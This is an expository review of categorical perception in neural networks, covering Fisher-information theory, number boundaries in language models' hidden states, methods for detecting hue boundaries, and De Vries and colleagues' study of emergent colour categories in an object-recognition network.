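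In the last hidden layer, only images on opposite sides of the cat–dog boundary were far apart. In the last convolutional layers, the distance between images also peaked clearly at the boundary, but different images of the same kind of animal were still separated. In the first convolutional layers, distance did not peak at the boundary. It mostly followed differences between the pixels, and its largest peak came where a tongue appeared in the animal's open mouth. The tongue did not affect the deeper, more categorical layers, and it doesn't help distinguish cats from dogs.

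Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal think this gradual change may explain why Liberman's listeners could tell sounds apart better than the way they labelled them predicted. If people discriminate using a layer before the final decision, they will do better across a boundary and still detect some differences within a category. The stretching would then be perceptual and would not require silent naming. Evidence from human colour vision supports this account less well, because people's discrimination thresholds dip at two category boundaries at most.

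For ImageNet, the researchers used pairs of images instead of morphs. They drew 1,000 pairs from the same class and 1,000 pairs from different classes, then measured the distance between the images in each pair. Their "categoricality index" is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of distances. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

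They applied the index to VGG16, a network with 16 layers of weights. With random weights, the index was flat across the layers. After ImageNet training, it was about the same as before in the first convolutional layers, rose in the intermediate ones and was highest in the last two dense layers, where every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. Training therefore separates the classes more in deeper layers. This does not show a discrimination peak, because a high index requires only that images of different classes are far apart on average. Two tight clusters with nothing between them would have a high index, without any measurement of how the activations change from one cluster to the other.

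The index was also lower in convolutional layers than in dense ones. In VGG16 the dense layers come last, so the difference could be due to depth alone. The digit networks are more informative because even the first hidden layer of a fully dense network scored higher than the convolutional layers of a convolutional one, although the two networks also differed in size. Any search for colour boundaries should therefore consider the layer. ResNet-18, which De Vries and colleagues tested, is convolutional almost to the end, so the cat–dog network is a closer comparison for it than a dense digit classifier.

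The derivation also assumes noisy neurons, but a trained network normally gives the same activations every time it receives the same image. Most of these simulations used dropout, which adds noise during training by randomly switching off neurons or scaling their activations. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal repeated the digit experiment without dropout and found that categoricality still increased with depth, though slightly less steeply. So noise during training helps the classes separate but is not necessary.

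### Stretching in one direction only

A real image can vary in thousands of ways, and a network has to learn which of them are relevant. The one-dimensional model leaves out this problem, which matters for colour. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) assume that images can be described by a small number of underlying features, and show that learning then requires the network to find the features that distinguish the categories and to be most sensitive to those features where the categories meet.

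With several features, F_cat becomes a matrix that gives the sensitivity of the category probabilities in every direction. For two categories, the matrix has only one eigenvalue above zero at each point, and it corresponds to the direction in which the odds change fastest. At the boundary, this direction is perpendicular to the boundary. Moving along the boundary keeps the odds even, so classification doesn't require the network to be sensitive to that movement. For more categories, the number of non-zero eigenvalues is at most one less than the number of categories.

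They illustrated this with three overlapping bell-shaped categories on a plane and a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. After training, F_code was largest at the boundaries and pointed across them, much as F_cat did. The network's sensitivity in the second direction shrank relative to the first during training, except near where all three categories overlap and both directions are useful.

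The same paper shows that when one category is broader than the other, the peak of F_cat shifts from the boundary towards the broader one. For example, with centres at −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9, the boundary is at about −0.09 and the peak is almost exactly at 0. That shift is small compared with the distance of 2 between the centres, but it can be large when one category is far broader than the other. A hue peak slightly to one side of a category boundary would therefore be compatible with the theory, especially if one of the two categories covers much more of the hue circle.

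Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also show that measuring x on a different scale changes both Fisher informations by the same factor at each point, so their ratio and the coding cost stay the same. A peak in F_code alone can appear or disappear depending on the scale, for example when hue steps are defined in a different colour space. Comparing F_code with F_cat on the same scale removes that ambiguity. However, the comparison requires knowing the category probabilities, and it is not obvious which categories to use for colour in an object-recognition network.

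These results all describe the best possible code for a wide network that has learned the full distribution of its data. Whether gradient descent on a finite set of images gets close to that code has to be tested empirically, and simulations suggest that it does for digits.

### What the theory predicts for colour

The boundaries in these experiments lie between classes the network was trained to distinguish. A network trained on ImageNet receives no labels for green or blue, so the theory does not directly predict a boundary between them.

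A network trained to label objects can have an indirect reason to stretch hue. If x is hue and the categories are the object labels, F_cat measures how quickly the label probabilities change when an object's hue changes and everything else about it stays the same. Suppose the photographs include lemons and limes, which have similar shapes. As a fruit's hue moves from yellow to green, the probable label changes from lemon to lime, so F_cat peaks in between and the network should stretch hue there. Suppose the photographs also include cars in every colour, and repainting a car leaves all the label probabilities unchanged. F_cat is then zero for cars, and registering their hue doesn't help the network classify them.

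The theory thus predicts colour boundaries only at hues where colour helps to separate the object classes. Those hues need not be the ones where people switch from one colour name to another. With 1,000 classes, F_cat can be non-zero in up to 999 directions, so hue could easily be one of them, but there may be no single hue that separates many classes. If lemons and limes divide at one hue and two species of bird at another, the peaks might blur together in a layer that treats hue the same way for all objects.

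The prediction is even less certain because it depends on the layer. The deepest layers show the strongest effects of the taught classes, but they are also the most likely to discard information that doesn't distinguish them. They might stretch differences in hue for fruit and almost discard them for cars. Early layers keep more information about hue and, judging by the cat–dog results, mostly reflect the pixels.

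The theory is also hard to apply to the test images, because the coding cost is an average over the training stimuli. Plain patches of colour, or the coloured words that De Vries and colleagues used, hardly ever occur among photographs of objects, so how the network represents them barely affects the cost. Applying the theory to such images assumes that the network represents hue in them as it does in photographs.

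If an ImageNet network has hue boundaries, the theory is one possible explanation, and it can be tested. An experimenter could recolour photographs in small steps of hue, record how fast the network's 1,000 output probabilities change, and compute an approximate F_cat from them. If the theory is right, the distances between activations should be large at the same hues where F_cat is large. A peak in distance with no matching peak in F_cat would need another explanation.

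### Warping that comes from the form of the input

In the cat–dog series, for example, the tongue made the pixels of neighbouring images differ widely, so the early layers separated those images widely, and no category was involved.

In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Jon-Paul Cacioli tested six language models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families, with between 3.8 and 9.2 billion parameters. He studied the points where written numbers gain a digit, between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100. He placed the numbers from 4 to 20 in sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed" and measured the cosine distance between the activations for every pair of numbers. He then compared two accounts of those distances. In the first, distance depends only on the difference between the numbers' logarithms. The second adds a fixed extra distance for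 any pair on opposite sides of the boundary between 9 and 10.

The table shows how much adding the extra distance improves the rank correlation with the measured distances, averaged over the layers Cacioli selected for his main analysis. A negative figure means the purely continuous account fitted better.

| Proposed boundary | Improvement, lowest to highest of the six models |
|---|---|
| 10 (one digit to two) | 0.023 to 0.087 |
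| 15 (control) | negative in all six |
| 100 (two digits to three) | 0.162 to 0.476 |
| 150 (control) | 0.012 to 0.042 |
| 22°C (roughly where "cold" becomes "hot") | −0.069 to −0.009 |
| Made-up words in a stated order | 0.004 to 0.017 |

The effect was modest at 10 and large at 100. The step from 9 to 10 was between 1.4 and 2.3 times as long as the average step between other neighbouring numbers, while the corresponding ratio at 15 was close to 1. Only Gemma and Qwen could sort the numbers by digit count when asked, so a model can have the stretch without being able to sort by the category. Cacioli concludes that an abrupt change in the form of the input is enough to produce the geometry of categorical perception.

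The temperature result partly supports this. The models' training data presumably included "hot" and "cold" many times, yet their activations show no extra distance between the two. But "hot" has no fixed threshold, since a hot bath is much cooler than a hot oven, and Cacioli accepts that a sharper category would be a better test. A category with a blurred boundary has a low F_cat everywhere, so Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's theory would also predict little stretching at 22°C.

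Llama is a harder case for the input-driven account. Language models receive text as tokens, chunks of text that each have an identification number. Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi use one more token for 10 than for 9, so the form of their input changes there. Llama uses a single token for each number, token 24 for 9 and token 605 for 10. Cacioli argues that the change in the number of characters must be enough to produce the effect in Llama, but Llama does not receive the characters, and nothing in its input marks 10 as longer than 9. It must have learned the difference during training from how people use one-digit and two-digit numbers in text, and Cacioli attributes part of the effect to such statistics.

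Llama's stretch at 10 therefore doesn't fit either description well, because nobody taught the model the category "two-digit number" and the format of its input doesn't impose the boundary. A vision network might likewise acquire hue boundaries from regularities in photographs that no one would predict from the object labels or the RGB format.

Cacioli compared a version of Llama trained only to predict text with one also trained to follow instructions, and found a similar stretch in both. This rules out instruction training as the cause, but not the text training that both versions shared. An untrained copy would be more informative, because any stretch in it must come from the input and the architecture.

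He also tested whether the stretch affects what a model does. In the instruction-trained Llama, he pushed the activations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers and recorded the change in the model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger. The confidence measure changed by 0.62 when he did this at layer 5, but by only 0.018 at layer 16, in the middle of the network, where the stretch was stronger. A clear boundary in a layer's geometry is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it at that layer, although this test covered only one model and one task.

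Changing a vision network's training labels would be another way to separate the possible causes of a hue boundary. An experimenter could train two copies of a network on the same photographs, one with the usual object labels and the other with labels unrelated to colour, such as whether the photograph is upside down. The boundary should weaken or move in the second copy if it depends on the object classes, and stay where it is if it comes from the RGB format.

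## How can an unlabelled boundary be detected in a frozen network?

To find out whether a hue boundary moves when the training labels change, an experimenter needs a way to locate it in a network that has no outputs for colour. Two of the five main methods directly measure how well the network separates neighbouring colours. The experimenter can measure the distance between the activations for those colours (representational distance) or train a read-out to tell them apart. The other three methods show how a read-out groups colours, and the experimenter has to infer discrimination from that. The experimenter can train a read-out on a few colours and see how it sorts all the others, measure how quickly a read-out learns different groupings, or supply a typical example of each category and see which one each colour is closest to.

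### Distances and odd-one-out tests

Measuring representational distance requires no further training. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal chose cosine distance because it allows comparisons between layers with different numbers of neurons. It depends only on the proportions among the activations, so if a change of hue doubled every activation in a layer, the cosine distance would be zero. They suggest also trying measures that include response strength. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli repeated his analysis with Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points in activation space. The account with a boundary still fitted better than the continuous one at every layer in his main analysis.

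Cosine distance grows roughly with the square of a small step, so it magnifies small errors in spacing. If one pair of colours is 10 per cent further apart than the rest, its cosine distance will be about 21 per cent larger.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also measured precision in units of the stimulus itself. They added noise to a layer's activations, then searched for the stimulus that would have produced the same pattern without noise. Repeating this 10,000 times for one stimulus gives a spread of estimates, and the narrower the spread, the more precisely the layer encodes that stimulus. In a toy network with one stimulus dimension and two overlapping categories, the spread was narrowest at the boundary. Hue also varies along a single dimension, so the method would suit it.

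A read-out can measure discrimination with a task closer to those given to people. Akbarinia (2025), in *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, trained one on an odd-one-out task. It receives a frozen network's activations for four images of the same shape, three in one colour and one in another, and picks the odd image. Akbarinia drew the training colours at random from the whole RGB range, so the task did not favour any colour category. The study used this read-out to assign colours to categories, but it could also produce a discrimination curve if it were tested on hues one small step apart and its accuracy plotted around the hue circle. Guessing would give an accuracy of 25 per cent.

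The steps would have to be small enough for the read-out to make mistakes, because a read-out that is always right has no peak. Cacioli planned for this problem in a task where language models chose the larger of two numbers. Before collecting data, he decided not to evaluate his predictions about discrimination if accuracy reached 99 per cent or fell to 51 per cent.

The read-out's training can also influence the curve. Akbarinia's read-out was trained on colours drawn at random from the RGB cube. Two such colours are on average about two-thirds of the cube's edge apart, so its training included few small differences. Training it on neighbouring hues would add small differences, but the experimenter would then have to decide which hues count as equally far apart.

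### Why a stretched code holds a boundary in place

De Vries and colleagues modelled their test for boundary invariance on an experiment with pigeons. As *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* describes, researchers trained the birds to match colours to one of three samples, then showed them new colours. When the researchers repeated this with different training colours, the birds switched from one sample to another at similar hues. De Vries and colleagues trained their read-outs on narrow bands that together covered 20 per cent of the hue circle. They then tested each read-out at 100 hues and took its most frequent answer for each.

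An example shows why a boundary that stays in place suggests a stretched representation. Suppose that colours are numbered from 0 to 100 and that the network represents each one by a single number, f. This number starts at 0 and rises by 1 per step, except between colours 45 and 55, where it rises by 9. It is therefore 45 at colour 45, 135 at colour 55 and 180 at colour 100. A read-out learns two training colours and places its boundary where f is midway between their values.

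If the training colours are 20 and 70, their f values are 20 and 150, and the midpoint is 85. At stimulus 45, f is 45 and rises by 9 per step, so it reaches 85 after 40/9, or about 4.4, steps. The boundary is therefore at 49.4. The table gives the boundary for other training colours, and for an even code in which f rises by the same amount at every step.

| Training colours | Boundary with the stretched code | Boundary with an even code |
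|---|---|---|
| 20 and 70 | 49.4 | 45 |
| 30 and 80 | 50.6 | 55 |
| 5 and 60 | 48.1 | 32.5 |
| 40 and 95 | 51.9 | 67.5 |
| 5 and 35 | 20 | 20 |
| 15 and 45 | 30 | 30 |

Moving the training colours from 20 and 70 to 30 and 80 moves the boundary by 10 steps with the even code but by only 1.1 with the stretched one. For small shifts, the boundary moves by the size of the shift multiplied by the ratio of f's average slope at the two training colours to its slope at the boundary. This ratio is 1/9 for the stretched code. Invariance therefore depends on how stretched the code is at the boundary compared with at the training colours.

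In the last two rows, there is no stretch between the training colours. The read-out still has to put a boundary somewhere, and that boundary moves with the training colours. The same will happen to some boundaries in a hue experiment if the read-out has more training bands than the network has stretches. De Vries and colleagues did not know how many categories to expect, so they varied the number of bands and added up the boundaries from all the read-outs. Fixed boundaries then accumulate at the same hues, while moving ones spread out around the hue circle.

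A real boundary can look unstable when a training colour falls inside a stretch. With training colours at 50 and 80, the boundary is at 53.9, and moving both colours by one step shifts it by 0.56 of a step, five times as far as when both are outside the stretch. A few diagonal segments among the vertical lines are therefore only weak evidence against a boundary.

### Speed of learning and focal colours

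The same code shows why a read-out should learn some groupings faster than others. Stimuli 10 and 40 are 30 steps apart, and their f values differ by 30. Stimuli 35 and 65 are also 30 steps apart, but their f values differ by 110, so a read-out that must give 35 and 65 the same answer has to ignore a much larger difference.

De Vries and colleagues used this idea to search for boundaries. For each proposed set of seven boundaries, they trained a read-out on colours from two narrow bands per category, one just inside each of the category's two boundaries. If a proposed boundary was misplaced, the read-out would have to group colours that the network separates. Each read-out was trained for only three passes through its images, too few to reach its best performance, so its score reflected how easily it learned. The search began with 100 random sets of boundaries and repeatedly recombined the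 more successful ones.

This search always returns seven boundaries because the researchers chose that number after their invariance experiment, so it would return seven even if the network represented hue evenly. In that case, though, rotating the whole set of boundaries around the hue circle would not change its score, so repeated searches should end in different places. If the searches agree, some positions must suit the network better than others. But the score measures how easily a read-out groups colours, which also depends on how the read-out is trained and which other categories it has to learn at the same time.

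Using focal colours, the best examples of each category, gives the experimenter's choices more influence over the result. Akbarinia tested the odd-one-out read-out on sets of four images with no correct answer. Two images showed the colour being tested, and the other two each showed the focal colour of a different category, such as green and blue. If the read-out picked the focal green as the odd one out, this counted as a vote for blue. Akbarinia repeated this for all 28 pairs of eight focal colours and assigned the test colour to the category that won overall.

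This procedure assigns every colour to a category, so it always produces boundaries. If the focal colours in the worked example are fixed at 20 and 70, the boundary is at 49.4 with the stretched code and at 45 with the even one, but one cannot tell from either number alone whether the code is stretched. The method can show whether a network divides colours where people do, but the number of categories and their centres come from people. Akbarinia found that simply assigning each colour to the nearest focal colour in RGB matched people's categories for 68 per cent of colours. Moving the focal colours and checking whether the boundaries stay in the same place would turn the procedure into a test of invariance.

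Recording only the winning category also hides how narrowly it won. If the read-out votes for blue 51 per cent of the time with one network and 49 per cent with another, the colour changes category although the networks hardly differ. Akbarinia therefore compared the full pattern of votes as well as the winners.

### Sharper discrimination on which scale?

The worked example has a weakness that affects all five methods. Suppose the experimenter relabels every stimulus with its value of f, so that the scale runs from 0 to 180, without changing the network or the colours. The code now rises by exactly 1 per step everywhere, so the discrimination peak disappears. The invariance disappears too. The training colours that were at 20 and 70 are now at 20 and 150, with the boundary at 85, and moving both training colours by 10 of the new units moves the boundary by 10.

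A network therefore discriminates "more sharply" at some hue only relative to a scale on which the steps are equal. A peak means something different on each plausible scale.

| Scale | What equal steps have in common | What a peak would mean |
|---|---|---|
| RGB distance | The same change in pixel values | The network amplifies some changes in its input more than others |
| HSV hue | The same angle on the hue circle | Nearly the same as for RGB distance, if saturation and brightness are at their maximum |
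| CIELAB or CIELUV | Roughly the same difference in appearance to people | The network separates these colours more than their appearance would predict |
| Human thresholds | The same number of just-noticeable differences | The network is more sensitive here, relative to other hues, than people are |
| Distances in an untrained network | The same change in activations before training | Training increased sensitivity here more than elsewhere |

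HSV and RGB agree closely for small steps because one degree of hue along an edge of the RGB cube always changes a single channel by 4.25 on its scale of 0 to 255. They differ at the six corners, where one channel stops changing and another starts. De Vries and colleagues chose HSV hue because it stays close to the network's input. They explain that the alternatives either stretch and compress parts of the RGB cube or leave out many of its colours, particularly yellow.

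CIELAB and CIELUV are standard colour spaces designed so that equal distances look about equally different. Their distances differ greatly from distances in HSV hue. On a standard screen, cyan and blue are about 169 CIELAB units apart, while blue and magenta are only about 58 apart, although both pairs are 60 degrees apart in HSV hue. A network that responded evenly to HSV hue would therefore change about three times as much per CIELAB unit between blue and magenta as between cyan and blue. An experimenter who used CIELAB might report a peak around purple that came entirely from the scale.

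A scale based on human thresholds has a similar problem. It includes the effects of the eye's cone cells, which a network does not have, so an uneven result may reflect the eye more than the network. The scale is useful for testing whether a network is more categorical than people, but much less useful for testing whether the network has boundaries of its own.

The untrained network is the best reference for that question. Dividing the distance between two colours after training by their distance before training gives a ratio that doesn't depend on how the hue scale is numbered. If the untrained network in the worked example had an even code, each small step inside the stretch would produce nine times as much change after training as before, whether the experimenter numbered the stimuli from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 180. The comparison still depends on a reference, a particular architecture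 with random weights, but that reference is relevant to what training did.

Between the corners of the RGB cube, these colour scales change smoothly relative to one another, so a poor choice of scale is more likely to produce a broad hump than a spike a few degrees wide. A narrow peak far from any corner is therefore harder to attribute to the scale.

### Controls for a convincing test

The experimenter should measure the distances between the images themselves, using the same formula as for the activations, because a cosine measure can show peaks at red, green and blue before the image enters the network. This can happen even with a plain patch of colour. Between hues of 0 and 10 degrees, and again between 50 and 60 degrees, green rises by a sixth of its range while red stays at its maximum. The Euclidean distance between the RGB values is the same for both pairs, but the cosine distance,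 before any rescaling of the pixel values, is 0.0136 for the first pair and 0.0041 for the second. Luminance also changes with HSV hue, so it needs a check too. De Vries and colleagues repeated their test with distractors and backgrounds of varying luminance.

Similar reasoning applies when researchers compare a network with human categories. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) measured the cosine distances between 330 colour samples in eleven frozen networks. It compared these with distances derived from a colour-naming survey, which it represented as 86 overlapping categories. Colours with different names usually look different, so a network could match the survey just because its distances reflect how different colours look. The paper therefore used a partial correlation, which measures the agreement that remains after accounting for the perceived difference between the colours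 (ΔE2000). For OpenCLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, the correlation on pictures of shaded spheres fell from 0.44 to −0.03 after this correction, so differences in appearance could explain all of its apparent agreement with human categories.

A convincing test also needs several networks. Akbarinia trained each read-out five times and got almost identical categories, so the read-out's random starting weights had little influence. The underlying network was the same each time, so an experimenter should also retrain it from different starting weights and try other architectures. The experimenter should run the read-out tests, as well as the distance test, on untrained networks too. In their reply to reviewers of *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, the researchers reported that a network with random weights gave noisy results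 but still had "a general tendency to form invariant borders". Some invariance may therefore come from the architecture, so researchers need to explain the amount that training adds.

Comparing different kinds of read-out would reveal boundaries that depend on how the read-out learns. A simple alternative to the trained read-out is to average the activations for each training colour and assign every new colour to the nearest average. This follows the midpoint rule in the worked example and involves no gradual learning. If the two methods put a boundary at clearly different hues, the frozen network alone does not determine its position.

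Finally, the experimenter should predict the boundaries before looking for them. Cacioli registered eight hypotheses before collecting data. He fixed in advance both the boundary, at the point where numbers gain a digit, and the size of the extra distance in his model, so he could not adjust either to fit the results. He predicted that adding a boundary at 15 or 150 would not improve the fit. Adding one at 150 did improve it slightly in at least four of the six models, although Cacioli describes the effect as absent at the control points. A continuous account with slightly the wrong shape could produce a gain that small almost anywhere, so the fact that the gain at 100 was much larger is more informative than the fact that the fit improved there at all.

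For hue, the prediction could come from the boundaries that people use on the same screen, or from boundaries found in one group of networks and then tested in a second group. It should include a margin of error, partly because the peak in sensitivity can lie slightly to one side of the category boundary, as Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show. The margin has to be narrow to limit matches by chance. Suppose a network has seven boundaries on a hue circle of 100 steps, and a human boundary counts as a match if it lies within three steps of one of them. The matching zones can cover up to 42 per cent of the circle, so about three of seven boundaries placed at random would match. With a margin of one step, about one would match.

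## Do colour boundaries appear in a network trained only to recognise objects?

*Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, by Jelmer de Vries, Arash Akbarinia, Alban Flachot and Karl Gegenfurtner, is the founding study of hue boundaries in object-recognition networks. When they began, they knew of no earlier work from which to predict how many boundaries they would find. Later work has tested their findings with other networks and measures. The network experiments borrow a good deal from laboratory work like the measurements of human colour thresholds that Gegenfurtner had already made with Witzel.

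The researchers made their claim more modest before publication. In their June 2021 preprint, which had no human data, they reported strong evidence that colour categories can emerge as object recognition develops. Reviewers asked them to add a comparison with people, test other networks and weaken their claims about language. In the version eLife published in December 2022, the researchers conclude that learning basic visual skills can contribute to a categorical representation of colour.

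### Why test a network?

Most recent attempts to explain colour categories had modelled communication, with categories forming because speakers need to tell each other efficiently which colour they mean. These models predict the shapes of real colour categories well, but infants who cannot yet speak and several kinds of animal also seem to treat colours categorically. De Vries and colleagues suspected that the models succeed because they include how useful each colour is for picking out objects. If so, a system that learns to recognise objects without communicating about colour might develop categories too. A network is convenient for testing this because researchers can control all its input and train it on a single task, which they cannot do with any animal.

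Many earlier studies of colour in such networks borrowed their approach from physiology and examined how individual neurons respond. De Vries and colleagues expected categories to arise in later processing, so they used the methods of psychophysics, which infers how an observer represents stimuli from the observer's choices. For the same reason, they put their read-out on the last layer before the object scores. In ResNet-18, that layer represents each image as 512 numbers, and whatever the network uses to name an object has to pass through them. The researchers argue that if colour is categorical there, the categories probably help the network recognise objects. That inference is somewhat hasty, because a layer can inherit structure from earlier layers that the task neither needs nor removes.

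### Nine hundred read-outs

Each test image was 224 pixels square, the size of the network's training images, and showed the word "color" somewhere on a mid-grey background. The word was about 100 pixels wide and set in one of five fonts. The researchers used a word because letters contain edges in many orientations, which gives the network's neurons more to respond to than a plain patch would.

The researchers spaced the training bands evenly around the hue circle, one for each output of the read-out. With four outputs, the band centres were 90 degrees apart and each band was 18 degrees wide. With nine outputs, the centres were 40 degrees apart and each band was 8 degrees wide. They trained each read-out on 500 images from each band, going through the images five times. They then tested it with 60 new images at each of the 100 hues and recorded a boundary wherever its most frequent answer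 changed.

They did this 150 times for each number of outputs from four to nine, moving the bands slightly each time, which makes 900 read-outs. The researchers chose numbers on either side of six because six of the eleven basic English colour terms (red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple) name colours on the hue circle. Bevil Conway, who reviewed the paper, asked why they had not used a range of two to twenty. They replied that their reason was not strong, and that they would have changed the range if the results had suggested it fitted badly.

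With six outputs, the boundaries stayed largely in place when the bands moved. The researchers then counted how often a boundary fell at each hue across all 900 read-outs. The counts peaked at seven or eight hues, and a standard peak-finding program identified seven.

"About seven" describes the result better than "seven". A read-out normally has as many boundaries as outputs, so the 900 read-outs would produce about 5,850 boundaries, or 6.5 each on average. Read-outs with four outputs have too few boundaries to cover all seven places, and those with nine have two boundaries elsewhere. The total therefore includes both boundaries that the network holds in place and boundaries that result from the number of outputs. The peaks also differ considerably in height, and whether a small bump counts as a peak depends on the program.

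Conway thought the boundary between red and orange looked "especially willfully placed". The researchers answered that the boundary was clearer when they varied the luminance of the images, and that it also appeared in other analyses, including a search that did not start from the positions they had already found. This is a reasonable defence of that boundary, but it does not establish how many other boundaries there are.

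With six outputs, a few read-outs oddly classified hues between orange and green as cyan, and others classified hues near the boundary between pink and purple as green or blue. The researchers suspect that these read-outs were partly relying on luminance, because yellow and cyan words are both much brighter than blue ones. The odd classifications disappeared when distractors made luminance unreliable, and also when the read-out had more bands to separate, which makes luminance less useful.

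At Conway's suggestion, the researchers also placed each training band at one edge of a category they had found, right beside the boundary, and moved it to the other edge in nine steps. If the network represented hue evenly, the boundaries would have moved by nearly the width of a category. The researchers report that the boundaries stayed close to the category edges. They ran this test after seeing the first results, so it confirms the positions in the same network but doesn't test a prediction about a new one.

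### How much did the boundaries move?

The lines on the plot were judged vertical only by eye, so De Vries and colleagues also measured the movement. They compared the classifications of the 150 seven-output read-outs around the hue circle, one pair of read-outs at a time. For each pair, they shifted one set of classifications along the hue scale until it best matched the other, and recorded the size of the shift.

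Suppose one read-out's training bands lie three steps further around the circle than another's. If the boundaries follow the bands, the two read-outs' answers will match best when one set is shifted by three steps. If the frozen network fixes the boundaries, the answers will match best without a shift. Seven evenly spaced bands are about 14 steps apart, so the best shift can be anything from 7 steps in one direction to 7 in the other. Fixed boundaries should produce mostly shifts of two steps or less, and moving boundaries should spread the shifts over the whole range.

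The researchers compared the boundary shifts they found with two simulations. For the categorical simulation, they trained a new ResNet-18 from scratch to sort colours into the seven categories they had found, then tested it the same way as the object-trained network. For the continuous one, they calculated what would happen if every boundary moved exactly as far as the training bands.

| Comparison | Overlap with the object-trained network |
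|---|---|
| Network trained directly on seven colour categories | 74% |
| Boundaries that move with the training bands | 48% |

The object-trained network differed significantly from both. The researchers attribute its difference from the categorical simulation to noise, since a network trained directly on colour categories should represent them with less noise than one trained on objects.

These percentages add up to more than 100, so if overlap means the area that two distributions share, the two simulations must overlap with each other by at least 22 per cent. Even a perfectly continuous network would then overlap somewhat with the categorical simulation. The result is clearly nearer to fixed boundaries than to moving ones, but the boundaries could still move a fair amount.

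The sizes of the overlaps are better evidence than the significance tests, which add little. The 150 read-outs form 11,175 pairs, and each read-out appears in 149 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which assumes that they are independent.

### The same task for ten people

The researchers added the human experiment in response to the reviewers and kept it as close to the network's task as they could. Ten observers took part, including De Vries and Akbarinia. Each observer put a finger on a white circle in the middle of an iPad screen, and the circle shrank away and reappeared as a coloured ring. Seven coloured disks lay on a half-circle around the ring. The observer tapped the disk most similar to it in colour, and no choice counted as right or wrong.

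The disks corresponded to the training bands. They were evenly spaced around the same hue circle, and the whole set moved through 35 positions. The ring also took 35 hues, so each observer completed 35 × 35 = 1,225 trials, or 12,250 across all ten. All seven disks stayed on the screen throughout a trial, so observers didn't have to remember colours, but they could still silently name what they saw.

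People also tended to switch from one disk to the next at particular hues, whichever disks they could choose from. In both people and the network, the categories between red and yellow were narrow, the green category was the broadest, and some boundaries were firmer than others. When the researchers averaged the colours within each category to get a typical example, the examples from people looked much like those from the network. The researchers acknowledged in their reply to the reviewers that the boundary positions did not match exactly.

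To test whether the ten observers agreed, the researchers measured the correlation between their boundary counts and compared it with the correlation after rotating each observer's counts by a random amount. The observers agreed far more than expected by chance (*p* below one in a million). To decide how many people to recruit, the researchers had used different networks as stand-ins for observers. Six networks gave a significant result more than 95 per cent of the time, and the researchers recruited ten people to be safe.

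That test measures how closely people resemble one another, not how closely they resemble the network, which the researchers judge from the two sets of plots. The human hues were about 10 degrees apart, compared with 3.6 degrees for the network, so the positions of individual human boundaries are less precise and more likely to match the network's by chance. The similar pattern of narrow and broad categories is harder to explain by chance.

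The hue scale is a further problem for the human data. On a standard screen, red and yellow are about 114 CIELAB units apart, while yellow and green are only about 66 apart, although both pairs are separated by 60 degrees of HSV hue. Because the scale is stretched between red and yellow, boundaries there would stay in place even for someone who had no colour categories and simply tapped the disk that looked nearest, for the same reason that they do in a stretched network. The experiment shows where people divide this circle of screen colours, which gives the network something to match, but it cannot show that people perceive those colours categorically.

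A network has no cone cells, so the same explanation does not apply directly. The network might still respond to something in the pixels that also affects how the colours look. Luminance is an obvious candidate, since it rises more than fourfold from red to yellow and then falls by only about a quarter from yellow to green. Varying the luminance of the images left the network's boundaries in similar but not identical places, so luminance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

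### A search for the seven easiest categories

De Vries and colleagues also located the boundaries with an evolutionary search for the set of seven that a read-out learns most quickly. They used a search because there are far too many alternatives to compare them all with the boundaries they had already found, and any small selection would have been biased.

If a proposed category runs from hue 20 to hue 40 on the 100-step circle, the read-out trains on colours from 21 to 23 and from 37 to 39. In each generation of 100 sets, the search kept the ten best unchanged and made 90 new ones by combining pairs. It chose more than half of the parents from the best quarter and none from the worst quarter. When two parents had boundaries in nearly the same place, it averaged them, then drew seven boundaries from the combined list. Until the thirtieth generation, it also moved about one boundary in forty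 at random to keep some variety. By the fortieth, the best ten sets in a run hardly differed. Such a search can settle on a mediocre solution, so the researchers ran it twelve times from new random starting sets.

The runs placed most of the boundaries close to the peaks from the first experiment, although the search had no information about where those peaks were. This is good evidence that the positions are not an artefact of how the researchers counted boundaries. However, the runs used the same frozen network and coloured words as the first experiment, so they are a less independent test than an experiment with new materials.

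The search and the first experiment disagreed only on the boundary between green and turquoise, where the first experiment had not found a sharp peak. The researchers note that human observers also vary most at this boundary, but the network and people could be uncertain there for different reasons. The simplest conclusion is that both methods support six of the boundaries and the seventh is doubtful.

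The search cannot confirm that there are seven categories, because the researchers fixed that number in advance. Conway suggested letting the search choose the number of categories as well as their positions. The researchers explained that it would choose as few as possible, because a read-out with only one category is always right, and merging two neighbouring categories never adds errors and usually removes some. To get a sensible number, they would have had to decide how much accuracy an extra category is worth, and that decision would have determined the number.

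The network may well have some places where hue changes quickly and others where it changes slowly, but no exact number of categories. Counting only the highest peaks will give fewer than seven, while counting every bump may give eight.

### Crowded images

Coloured words on a grey background look unlike the photographs the network learned from, and the boundaries might have mattered only for such simple images. The next experiment therefore used more complex images. Each had three words in the same target colour, with two words in random colours drawn on top of them. The background also had a random hue, at half brightness. The read-out had to identify the target colour and ignore the others.

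The researchers again used seven narrow training bands, one in each category they had found. They moved the bands from the left edge of the categories to the right in ten steps and trained 15 read-outs at each step. Error rates were lowest when the bands were near the middle of the categories and rose towards the boundaries. The results again departed slightly from this pattern between green and turquoise.

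If the network represented hue evenly, the position of the bands should have made little difference, so the result supports the boundaries. The read-outs made more errors near a boundary, whereas a discrimination test would show fewer there. This is because they had to identify a colour, which is hardest where one category changes to another. The result therefore resembles the uncertain middle of an identification curve and does not show a discrimination peak.

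### Coloured drawings

Words also lack the large areas of uniform colour that real objects have. For the last experiment, De Vries and colleagues took doodles from a Google collection drawn by thousands of people and filled them with colour. They picked 14 kinds of object with clear outlines and fairly consistent shapes, including strawberries, crabs, school buses, ducks and sailboats.

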